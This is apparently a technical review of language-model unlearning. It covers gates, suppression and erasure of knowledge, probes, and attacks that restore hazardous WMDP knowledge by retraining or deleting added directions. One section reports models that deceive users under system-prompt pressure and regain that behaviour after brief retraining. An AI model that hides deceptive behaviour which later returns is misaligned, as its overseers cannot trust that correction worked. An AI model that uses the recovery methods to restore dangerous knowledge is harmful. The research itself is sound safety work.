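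Task R keeps the model from doing the same after r, so the block has to be selective. Accuracy on A fell from 0.91 to 0.33, which is chance, and retraining on B raised it to 0.76. Again, a shared inhibitor may not explain all of the recovery. Since r usually follows both a and b, relearning the rule for b also helps with a in any model that treats the two tokens alike.

### Moving data between the forget set and the retain set

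To find out how much of the recovery depends on a shared inhibitor, Qian and colleagues changed the unlearning but not the retraining. Their method, Layered Unlearning, works in stages. With two groups, A and B, the model first forgets A while retaining B and R. It then forgets both A and B while retaining only R.

In the first stage, an inhibitor that also acted on B would raise the retain loss, so the model learns one for A alone, using a cue that is present in A but not in B. In the second stage, it can add an inhibitor for B alone or one that covers both groups. Retraining on B then disables whatever blocks B. The inhibitor for A alone is inactive on B, so this retraining leaves it mostly unchanged.

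B is less certain to stay blocked when the model is retrained on A. Retraining on A disables the inhibitor for A and any inhibitor that A shares with B. If the shared inhibitor was the only thing blocking B, B comes back as well.

| | Points, ordinary | Points, layered | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A after unlearning | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy on A after retraining on B | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
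| Accuracy on B after unlearning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy on B after retraining on A | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Right after unlearning, the ordinary and layered models have almost the same scores, so testing their outputs would not tell them apart. They differ only when retrained. Both get the same retraining data, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.30 must come from how they unlearned.

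For the points, the barrier works in only one direction. Qian and colleagues illustrate why with a simplified layout in which A is in the centre of the square, B is in a ring around it and R is outside. In the first stage, forgetting A lowered the weights in the centre, while keeping B in class 1 raised the weights in the ring. The second stage lowered the weights in the ring too but preserved the difference between the ring and the centre. When retraining raised the weights in the ring again, those in the centre stayed too low for the classifier to put A back in class 1.

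For the tokens, the barrier works in both directions, which suggests that the second stage built an inhibitor for B alone. To locate the barrier, Qian and colleagues moved parts of the layered transformer into the ordinary one. With the layered model's attention weights, the ordinary model recovered only to 0.52 on A after retraining on B, compared with 0.75 without them. Moving only the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back made little difference (0.73). In a version of the model with no attention layer, retraining on one task produced almost no recovery on the other. The researchers don't explain how the attention weights produce the barrier.

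#### Why one change can hide many facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) offers a possible reason why a shared mechanism forms so easily. Palit, Draye and colleagues taught a transformer invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new biographies only, with no forget loss or retain loss. When the new answers overlapped with only some of the old ones, recall of the other old facts collapsed. Recall partly returned as training on the new facts continued, then slowly declined.

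They reproduced this in a two-layer network that stores each fact under a key, a vector that stands for the fact's subject. All the keys have a common component, whose share is $\alpha$. To leading order, the hidden vector $h_a$ of every old fact $a$ then moves in the same direction during training:

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. What the new facts have in common affects every stored fact at a rate set by $\alpha$, while the error on each new fact contributes to that fact's own hidden vector with a weight of only $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of new facts. The common change therefore comes first. It hides old facts but leaves the differences between their hidden vectors mostly intact. In the transformer, subtracting the common change eliminated the collapse.

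The examples in a forget set also share a topic and often a training target, such as the fixed random vector in RMU. By the same reasoning, short unlearning runs should first produce one change that covers the whole set, but Palit and colleagues did not test this.

### Layered Unlearning on a seven-billion-parameter model

Qian and colleagues then tested Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using RMU and SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO. They randomly divided the WMDP questions into three groups, A, B and C, and unlearned them in that order. They then retrained the model on the multiple-choice questions from one or two groups and tested it on the rest. The scores below are the best accuracy during retraining, and guessing would give about 0.25.

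| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| B | A | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| C | A | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| A | C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

With RMU, the barrier again works in only one direction. Retraining on a later group brings back less of A, but retraining on A brings back slightly more of C than after ordinary RMU. With SimNPO, layering gives some protection in both directions.

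Retraining on B raises layered RMU's accuracy on A by 0.16, about as much as the 0.14 for ordinary RMU. The layered model still ends with a lower score, but only because it starts lower, at 0.15, which is well below guessing. The result is clearer on a dataset that asks for the years of world events, where retraining on C leaves layered RMU's accuracy on A unchanged at 0.29 but raises ordinary RMU's from 0.30 to 0.54.

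The protection from layering seems to come from the changing retain sets rather than from giving each group a different random target vector. Qian and colleagues tested a version of ordinary RMU that has a separate vector for each group. After retraining on C, it recovered to 0.40 on A, close to the 0.43 of standard RMU, while its layered counterpart stayed at 0.25.

The barrier was weaker when the researchers retrained on raw text about group B's subject instead of group B's questions. Layered RMU then reached 0.44 on A, close to ordinary RMU's 0.48. The method also needs separate loss weights for each stage, and the number of pairs of groups the model must tell apart grows from three with three groups to six with four.

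All of these attacks used the same low learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which may make the barrier look stronger than it is. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained several unlearned versions of a Llama model on hazardous biology. With one defence, TAR, accuracy stayed at 0.31 at that learning rate but reached 0.61 within about 130 steps when the rate was five times higher.

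Qian and colleagues also did not test retraining on unrelated data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that fine-tuning image classifiers on the retain set alone could raise accuracy on the forget set from around 50% to nearly 100%. If an inhibitor gave way under such training, an attacker could remove it without having any of the forgotten material. The Zephyr experiments show a pattern of recovery that separate inhibitors would explain, but they did not locate an inhibitor inside the model.

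### A silenced feature in an autoencoder

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a model in which they could follow the forgotten signal itself. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compresses 16 numbers, called features, into four. Each feature is zero 90% of the time and otherwise takes a value between 0.2 and 1. The network computes

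$$h=Ex,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh+b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ is the four-dimensional hidden vector, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Column $e_i$ of the encoder $E$ is the direction in which feature $i$ enters the hidden vector. Row $u_i$ of the decoder $U$ and the bias $b_i$ read it out again, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

Sixteen features can't all have separate directions in four dimensions, so some have to overlap, which is known as superposition. In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues made the feature to be forgotten (the target) and one other (its partner) point in exactly opposite directions. This can also happen without being imposed. In a separate set of training runs, the two features ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

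Once the network could reconstruct its inputs, the researchers added a penalty on the target's output $\hat x_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(\hat x_i-x_i)^2+\hat x_t^{\,2}\right]$$

The penalty serves as the forget loss, and the errors on the other 15 outputs as the retain loss. The sum still includes the target's reconstruction error, but weights the penalty 16 times as heavily.

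This training turns off one output on every input, so the experiment can show what happens to a signal after the output that reflects it is turned off. Because the network doesn't have to recognise a topic, the experiment can't show how a gate detects when to block or when it makes mistakes.

#### The cost of deleting a shared direction

Suppose someone wants to edit the hidden vector so that the target disappears and the partner stays as it was. Let $t$ and $p$ be unit vectors along their directions, with cosine $\rho$ between them, and let the edit be a matrix $P$ with $Pt=0$ and $Pp=p$. Samanta and colleagues prove that

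$$\|P\|\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which the edit stretches any vector. To see why, split the partner's direction into a part along $t$ and a part along a perpendicular unit vector $s$, so that $p=\rho t+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$. The edit deletes the first part, so it has to rebuild all of $p$ from the second. This requires $Ps=p/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which stretches $s$ by the factor in the bound.

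The factor is only 1.15 at a cosine of −0.5. It rises to 2.3 at −0.9 and 7.1 at −0.99, so the edit also greatly amplifies anything other features contribute along $s$. At −1, no linear edit can keep one feature and delete the other.

Measurements in 30 networks with opposite directions match the geometry. Deleting the target's direction raised the average squared error on the partner from 0.020 to 0.046, slightly worse than the error of about 0.041 from always reporting the partner as absent. Training the decoder to silence the target left the partner's error at 0.020. Removal damaged a retained output that shared a direction with the target, and suppression did not, as the argument for gates predicts. The design guarantees part of this result, because with the encoder fixed, each output has its own weights and bias, so training one output cannot disturb another.

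#### Recovery by restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that the target's output is higher on a random input with the target than on a random input without it, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In 100 networks with opposite directions and a fixed encoder, the target's output had an AUROC of 0.505 after suppression. The researchers then restored only the target's bias, $b_t$, to its value before suppression, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. In a similar group of networks, it was 0.853 before suppression.

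The reason is visible in the readout. When the target occurs alone with value $m$, the score that goes into ReLU is

$$z_t=(u_t\cdot e_t)\,m+b_t$$

The factor $u_t\cdot e_t$ was still positive in all 100 networks, so the target raised its own score. But a low bias kept that score below zero, and ReLU turned every negative score into an output of zero. Restoring the bias raised some of the scores above zero, which made their outputs nonzero again.

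The recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained the target. Reversing the changes to both the target's decoder weights and its bias would restore the old output exactly, because the hidden vector never changed.

A stronger output alone is not evidence of recovery. To check this, the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes large negative scores visible. The output grew, but in all 100 networks it was larger for the partner alone than for the target alone, and detection across mixed inputs fell to 0.159. Even an empty input produced an average output of 0.77.

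Restoring the bias also worked less well in other designs. When the network learned its own encoder, detection rose only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, it rose from 0.509 to 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression shrank the output to about a twentieth of its size but left detection at 0.851, so the ranking was not hidden and did not need recovering.

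In the main experiment, the hidden signal survived because the researchers had frozen the encoder. The experiment shows that a usable signal can remain in the model when the output does not show it, but it does not show that the signal would survive if unlearning could change the encoder.

### Retained outputs can also weaken the target

When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the signal faded. The length of the target's direction $e_t$ fell from 0.200 to 0.002, and restoring the bias gave a detection score of 0.501, no better than chance. The score of a linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The signal also faded in networks where the target and its partner started at right angles, so the result did not depend on the two having opposite directions.

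To test whether the penalty on the target's output was the cause, the researchers took 30 networks whose outputs they had already suppressed with the encoder frozen, unfroze the encoder, and trained three copies of each network. The first copy trained only on the other 15 outputs, with the target still appearing in the inputs. The second trained on the same outputs, but with the target always set to zero in the inputs. The third trained only on the target's output, including the penalty.

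| Further training | Length of $e_t$ | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other outputs, target in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs, target set to zero | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Target's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

In this network, training with only the retain loss almost eliminated the target's direction, even though that loss covered the other outputs and not the target's. Training on the target's output alone left most of the direction in place, so the retain loss was responsible for the erasure.

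The target occurs independently of the other features, so it carries no information about them. Because it shares the hidden space, it still disturbs their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues express the cost with a formula for the average error on the retained outputs:

$$L_R(v)=L_R(0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

Here $v$ is the target's direction in the hidden space, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target's value, $n$ is the number of features, and $H$ measures how strongly each hidden direction affects the retained outputs. The added term is never negative, so gradient descent shrinks the parts of $v$ that affect the retained outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula assumes that the rest of the network is fixed and that the target does not change which ReLU units are active. Training in the experiment met neither condition exactly, so the evidence for the effect comes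 mainly from the comparison of the three copies.

In this case, removing the target lowers the retain loss. The earlier argument for gates assumed that retained answers need some of the forgotten knowledge, but here that knowledge only interferes with them. Real text will often fall between these two cases, because related facts tend to occur together. If the target were correlated with the retained features, part of its signal would help predict them, and the retain loss could preserve that part.

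In the copy trained with the target set to zero, the target's direction received exactly zero gradient and kept its full length. Retain sets in ordinary unlearning usually leave out the forgotten topic, so they may resemble this condition more than the one that caused the erasure. Training on them would push toward erasure only if some retain examples activated the forgotten features without needing them.

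Some information remained even where the direction had nearly vanished. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected the target with a score of 0.718 when the linear probe was close to chance. This signal was faint, and adding noise at 10% of the hidden vector's usual size lowered the score to 0.506. Someone relying only on the linear probe, or on a failed attempt to restore the output, would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

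#### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that training on retained data alone can first suppress knowledge and much later erase it (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*). They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these expansions, without penalizing the others.

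In one setup, the fine-tuning data kept three of a symbol's six expansions. The share of deleted expansions in the model's output soon fell from about half to nearly zero, but the model still represented deleted and kept expansions of the same symbol almost identically. It could also still read a deleted expansion in its input and use it to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

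Luo and colleagues attribute the late loss of the representation to random drift, as small errors in the weight updates accumulate. In the autoencoder, by contrast, training pushes toward erasing the target because doing so improves the retained outputs. The time to suppression grew in proportion to the inverse of the learning rate, and the time to loss of the representation grew with its inverse square, so halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, sped up this loss, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it.

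The researchers saw a similar delay in a transformer they trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one. If language model unlearning follows the same pattern, a typical short run would end long after the output changed but well before drift erased much of the knowledge.

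## How the model recognises the forgotten topic

A language model that blocks questions about dangerous viruses but still answers questions about cooking must contain some signal that separates the two topics. The small autoencoder needed no such signal. Pretraining has probably given the language model most of it before unlearning starts.

### Topic features in the original model

The most likely next word in a virology paper differs from the most likely next word in a recipe, so training on next-word prediction builds up internal signals for the topic of a text. These signals appear in the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. Researchers can often read them with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the components of an activation $h$ and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

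$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A probe that gives values near 1 on forget-topic text and near 0 elsewhere could serve as the gate $g(x)$. If a linear probe can pick out the topic this way, a few of the model's neurons can do much the same, since each neuron also takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function.

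Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, make such signals easier to inspect. Where the small autoencoder squeezed 16 features into four dimensions, an SAE expands an activation into thousands of features, nearly all of them zero on any given token. In its simplest form, leaving out a constant, it computes

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ determines when feature $i$ is active. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$.

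Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the ninth of 18 layers of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They trained it on general web text, without targeting biology. Feature 9163 activates on passages about natural selection, mutation and fitness. Its highest activation was 10.9 on WMDP biology questions and 2.6 on an equal amount of web text. The web passages that activated it covered similar subjects, such as adaptation and survival. The feature therefore tracks a broad subject rather than dangerous content, and a gate that relied on it could also activate on a harmless passage about evolution.

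### Telling invented authors apart

TOFU is a harder case because the forgotten and retained authors belong to the same topic. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) used principal component analysis to plot a model's internal vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. The vectors came from questions about forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had never seen. Before unlearning, the three groups overlapped. After gradient difference or NPO, the vectors for forgotten authors lay far from both other groups. If unlearning had made those authors unfamiliar to the model, their vectors should have stayed close to those for never-seen authors.

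The separation was also wider where forgetting was stronger, but this comparison covers only two models and two methods. Harder training could have increased both the separation and the forgetting without either causing the other.

The original model gave different answers about different authors, so it must already have had some way to tell them apart. Unlearning therefore did not create the recogniser from nothing, although the plots might give that impression. A plot of the two largest directions can miss a distinction that accounts for little of the total variation.

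An unlearning method that Ren and colleagues built, called GRUN, supports this reading. GRUN freezes the model and adds a small module at three of its later layers, which changes the activation at the last token of the question:

$$h'=h+g(h)\,\phi(h)$$

The function $\phi$ learns a correction that suppresses the answer, and the gate $g$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to apply. For Llama 3.1, which has eight billion weights, the gate has the same form as the linear probe above. With the NPO loss and 10 authors to forget, word overlap with the forgotten answers fell to 0.02 (on a 0 to 1 scale), while overlap with the retained answers stayed at 0.97. When NPO changed all the model's weights instead, the scores were 0.20 and 0.62. The first of the three gates takes its input from activations that training has not altered, so the frozen model apparently contained enough information to pick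 out 10 authors from 200. On TOFU, ordinary unlearning probably amplifies a distinction already present in the model.

GRUN normally trains its gate with an extra loss that labels each example as forget or retain. When Ren and colleagues dropped that loss, forgetting was still more effective than without a gate, especially with NPO. The gate therefore learned when to act from the forget and retain losses alone, as expected from the comparison of losses for a gated model. But GRUN provides the gate, whereas ordinary unlearning would have to form one from existing weights.

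### Neurons that RMU may reuse

RMU is more limited in how it can build a recogniser, because its standard implementation changes only the output weights of neurons in three layers. These weights determine what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. RMU doesn't change the input weights, which determine when the neuron fires.

This restriction still allows a gate. Let $a_j(x)$ be the activity of neuron $j$ on input $x$, and suppose, to keep the algebra simple, that training shifts the neuron's output weights by a multiple $\gamma_j$ of RMU's random direction $u$. What the layer adds to the residual stream then changes by

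$$\Delta(x)=\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,a_j(x)\Big)\,u$$

The sum in brackets is a linear probe on the neurons' activities, with the $\gamma_j$ as its weights. The forget loss pushes the sum toward the target length $c$ on virology papers, and the retain loss pushes it toward zero on Wikipedia. If a neuron has an activity of 4 on virology papers and 0.04 on Wikipedia, setting its $\gamma_j$ to $c/4$ would add the whole target vector on the papers and only 1% of it on Wikipedia. The activities in the first of the three layers are the same as in the original model, because nothing before them has changed.

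One hypothesis from 2024 is that RMU works roughly this way, by taking neurons that already fire on hazardous text and turning their output toward the random vector. The model would then recognise hazardous text with neurons it developed in pretraining. Some knowledge would also be truly lost, because the redirected neurons would no longer contribute their original output. That could explain why deleting the random vector from the residual stream restores only part of the model's accuracy on hazardous questions. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it directly in preliminary experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

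Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism differently. They attribute the growth in opposing influence to neurons other than the ones that support the answer, and call them "spurious unlearning neurons". RMU was one of the five methods in their neuron analysis. (No method adds neurons to the model, so these are existing neurons with a new role.)

However, their measurements are also compatible with RMU reusing existing neurons. They ranked neurons by how much support for the answer each had lost, ranked them again by how much opposition each had gained, and added up the top of each list. The totals can't be used to tell whether the same neurons appear in both lists. A neuron whose influence went from +1 to −5 would count as one unit of lost support and five of new opposition, so old neurons that training pushed far past zero would produce the same pattern as newly recruited ones. A neuron's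 influence also depends on how later layers use its activity, so it can change even if the neuron behaves as before. Finally, a neuron can fire on virology in general without supporting any particular answer. RMU could reuse such a neuron as a detector while the neurons that carry the answer stay intact.

### Gates that researchers build on purpose

Some unlearning systems leave the model's weights unchanged and add an external gate. Their designers know exactly what triggers the gate, so they can change how it recognises the forgotten topic and measure the effect.

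#### Sparse autoencoder features as triggers

Farrell and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to recognise the forgotten topic. They measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active in WMDP's biology texts and in WikiText. They discarded features active on more than about 1% of WikiText tokens and, from the rest, selected those active most often on the biology texts. While the model ran, they set each selected feature to a fixed negative value wherever it was active, which subtracts a large multiple of the feature's decoder vector from the residual stream.

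The selection rule, much like the paired losses, favours features that are common in the forget data and rare in the retain data. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a gate that uses more of the context, points out that the rule assumes features often active on forget text encode the knowledge to be removed.

A test with feature 9163 casts doubt on that assumption. The model gave the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 0.99. Deleting the feature by setting it to zero changed almost nothing. The probability began to fall only when the researchers set the feature to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. The feature was therefore useful for finding where to intervene, but the model didn't need it to answer. However, the feature was active mainly on the words of the correct option,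 so the intervention may have pushed the model away from that option in particular.

Farrell and colleagues then tested whether any large vector would produce unlearning once a feature had detected the topic. They kept the original encoder vectors as triggers and replaced each decoder vector with that of a randomly chosen feature. On Gemma 2 2B, this made unlearning much weaker and damaged the prediction of ordinary text more. On the older Gemma 2B, the random vectors worked as well as the originals.

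In the older model, detecting the topic and adding an arbitrary large vector was enough, much as in RMU, but in the newer one the vector's direction also mattered. It is unclear why, because the two experiments used different models, SAEs and layers (the third in the newer model and the ninth in the older one), and the researchers selected the features differently.

Neither experiment replaced the encoder vectors, so neither measured how much the results depend on the trigger. The closest evidence comes from the bat question, where Farrell and colleagues also intervened on randomly chosen active features. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but caused large side effects. Only biology-related features changed the answer with little other damage. However, choosing a different feature changes both the trigger and the added vector, so this test cannot separate their effects.

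#### A detector that combines many features

A gate can combine many features instead of relying on a few. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) built ARIA, which applies a linear detector to SAE features while the model writes its response. They trained the detector on the model's responses to forget and retain examples, labelled by set. For each feature, the detector receives the share of tokens so far on which the feature was active, its highest value, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. Once the detector's score reaches a threshold, ARIA answers "I don't know". Until then, the original model runs unchanged.

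If the substitute answer never reveals anything, recognition errors limit both kinds of failure:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\text{leakage}]\le \epsilon_f L_{\max},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\text{damage}]\le \epsilon_r U_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_f$ is the share of forget inputs that the detector misses, $\epsilon_r$ is the share of retain inputs on which it raises a false alarm, and $L_{\max}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the largest possible leakage and damage on one input. The second bound is the earlier expression for the damage from a gate, $rc$, with the worst case in place of the average. These bounds are not guaranteed for an unlearned model, because changing its weights can also alter its outputs on inputs where no gate acts.

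On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, ARIA lowered accuracy on the WMDP security questions while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The researchers examined which features caused the remaining damage on retain data and found signs that some reflected the style of the responses rather than the forgotten knowledge. The training labels, like the forget and retain losses, reward any feature that separates the forget set from the retain set, even if it is unrelated to the topic.

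#### A similarity threshold

GUARD-IT, a system by Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, does not use the model's own activations to recognise a topic. A separate sentence encoder with 22 million weights turns the question $x$ into a vector $\varphi(x)$. GUARD-IT compares this vector with the centres $m_j$ of clusters of forget-set texts and acts if

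$$\max_j \cos\big(m_j,\varphi(x)\big)\ge\tau$$

When the gate acts, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations away from the direction of the matching clusters. At the default threshold $\tau=0.55$, the gate acted on 86% of TOFU's forget questions and 1% of held-out questions.

Turani and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 on a Llama model with one billion weights. At 0.3 and below, the gate acted on many retain questions, and the model's general performance and fluency got worse as the rotation grew stronger. At 0.5 and above, both stayed stable, but forgetting was slightly weaker for questions near the boundary. This is because TOFU's retain questions most often scored around 0.42 in similarity, higher than ordinary web text, so a threshold of 0.3 catches many of them and a threshold of 0.5 lets most of them through.

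The researchers also removed the gate, merged all the cluster directions into one, and applied the rotation to every input. The small model's performance score fell from 0.60 to 0.00. A model with three billion weights kept a score of 0.52 to 0.54, but a combined score for forgetting and general performance fell from 0.66 to 0.50 when forgetting 1% of the authors. This test removed the gate and the clusters together, so it does not isolate the gate's contribution. The threshold tests, which changed only the gate, also showed damage when the gate acted too often.

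Replacing the sentence encoder with BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines, made no noticeable difference to the results. On TOFU, a recogniser needs little more than vocabulary. A language model has far richer features, so it should learn to recognise the forget set easily. But when vocabulary already separates the forget and retain sets, neither loss requires the model to learn anything deeper, and single words can become cues.

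### Whether recognition survives unlearning

The recogniser is visible in a system such as GUARD-IT, but researchers have to use probes to look for it in a model with changed weights. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, used probes to look for a recogniser of a behaviour rather than of a body of facts. Their two models, each with 32 billion weights, often agreed with a user's wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly when the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) included an instruction to please the user.

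Tang and Khanna trained two models to answer under this pressure as they had answered without it. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained probes at every eighth layer to distinguish prompts with pressure from prompts without it. They also measured the direction from the average activation without pressure to the average activation with it.

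| | QwQ | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between old and new directions, layer 8 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Average position of pressured prompts along the old direction, layer 56, before training | +176 | +210 |
| The same position after training | −171 | −126 |

In both models, probe accuracy was 0.99 before training and between 0.93 and 0.99 afterwards, where guessing would give 0.5. The early layers responded to the pressure almost as before, but the late layers' response changed sign. Tang and Khanna conclude that the models still detected the trigger and that training had added an opposing shift late in the network. This would help explain why ten steps of retraining on deceptive answers brought the behaviour back.

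The probe's task was easy. Prompts with pressure contain instructions that the others lack, so a probe could succeed by detecting those instructions rather than the pressure itself. The main training method in these tests also had no retain loss, and Tang and Khanna did not probe models after NPO or RMU. The result shows that a model can still distinguish two kinds of input after it has come to behave the same way on both, but not that paired losses build a gate.

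### A readable distinction may go unused

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the rest of the model may make little use of it. In Tang and Khanna's own results, probes could still read the context almost perfectly after training, but the context had much less influence on what QwQ wrote. Its written reasoning mentioned the user in only 34% of responses under pressure, down from 99.8%, and it followed harmless instructions in the system prompt 74.8% of the time, down from 94.2%.

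Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, deleted the information that a probe reads to test whether the model uses it. They studied Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights that can recite several common texts, such as software licences. They trained probes to tell these memorised texts from unmemorised paraphrases, and tested each probe on a text left out of its training. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that compared two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. At the fourth layer, the difference was 0.643.

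They then removed the probe's direction $\hat w$, a vector of length 1, from the residual stream at that layer:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

The advantage fell to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised texts. Their log-probability dropped by at most 0.116 nats per token, which makes each token at most about 11% less probable on average. The direction that revealed memorisation was therefore mostly separate from whatever produced the recitation. Part of the signal reappeared in later layers after the deletion.

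This probe detected memorisation rather than topic, so the result doesn't show that a gate ignores topic features. It does show why a probe alone cannot identify what triggers the gate. A stronger test would delete the topic direction from an unlearned model and ask it about the forgotten topic again. If the block stopped, the gate must have depended on that direction. If the block continued, the gate might use another signal, or later layers might have rebuilt the deleted direction.

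Probe scores can also stay high in a model that hardly works. Gradient ascent raised Pythia-70M's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 191 to 10,198, but the probe's score at the last layer remained at 0.929. Rupa and Andy let the probe reverse all its answers if that improves its score, so with only seven texts even an uninformative probe would average about 0.66. An untrained copy of the model with random weights had an average advantage of 0.188 across layers, against 0.323 for the trained model. More than half of the apparent memorisation signal could therefore come from the network's architecture and the wording of the texts.

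Low probe accuracy can also mislead. Rupa and Andy trained the model to shrink the difference that the probe detects, and a new probe at the last layer then classified every held-out text wrongly. Reversing this probe's answers made all of them correct, so the information was still present. A probe with no information would be right about half the time. The change of sign in Tang and Khanna's late layers could similarly cause a probe trained before unlearning to misclassify pressured prompts as neutral, even though a new probe can still separate them.

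## What the block does to the model's computation

After the model recognises the forgotten topic, a separate step later in the computation spoils its answer. The form of this step depends on the forget loss. RMU adds a large vector to the residual stream in the early layers. Gradient difference and NPO make more scattered changes, which are harder to find and undo. When researchers can undo a change without teaching the model anything about the topic, the accuracy it regains measures how much knowledge the block was hiding.

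### The vector that RMU adds

In 2024, two researchers compared Zephyr-7B before and after it was trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and computer security. On hazardous prompts, the two models had similar activations up to the start of layer 8, where the RMU loss applies. At that point, the unlearned model's activation vectors became much longer and pointed in a different direction. Its output on these prompts was gibberish, such as the word "The" followed by a long run of line breaks.

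A long vector can ruin the output even though RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, because each of those layers rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it. If the added vector is ten times as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, as a random direction nearly always is, rescaling shrinks the original content to about a tenth of its normal size. The later layers then process mostly meaningless input.

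The researchers estimated the added direction by subtracting the original model's average activation on hazardous prompts from the unlearned model's. They did this separately for biology and security, then removed both directions from the residual stream throughout the unlearned model. This made the output coherent again and closed about 71% of the WMDP accuracy gap between the two models in biology and about 45% in security. Removing a direction adds no facts, so the weights must still have held the knowledge behind the recovered answers.

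The recovery also shows that RMU did not fully minimize its forget loss. That loss reaches zero only when the activation exactly equals the random vector, in which case deleting the vector would leave an activation of zero. In the real model, enough of the original content remained alongside the vector that later layers could use it once the vector was deleted.

The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. When the researchers asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common drug, the original model output one, while the repaired model produced a fluent answer that none was known. That knowledge may have been lost when RMU redirected the neurons, or it may still be there but blocked by changes that two average directions, measured at a single token, do not capture.

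### The same repair on other methods

A 2026 comparison tested the repair on six unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, two of which used an extra regulariser called ILU. It also tested the effect of further training on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Unlearning method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After deleting the direction | After training on mathematics | Change in MMLU from that training |
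|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 | −1.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | No confirmed recovery | 44.3 | +2.4 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | No confirmed recovery | 54.1 | +29.8 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | −6.2 |

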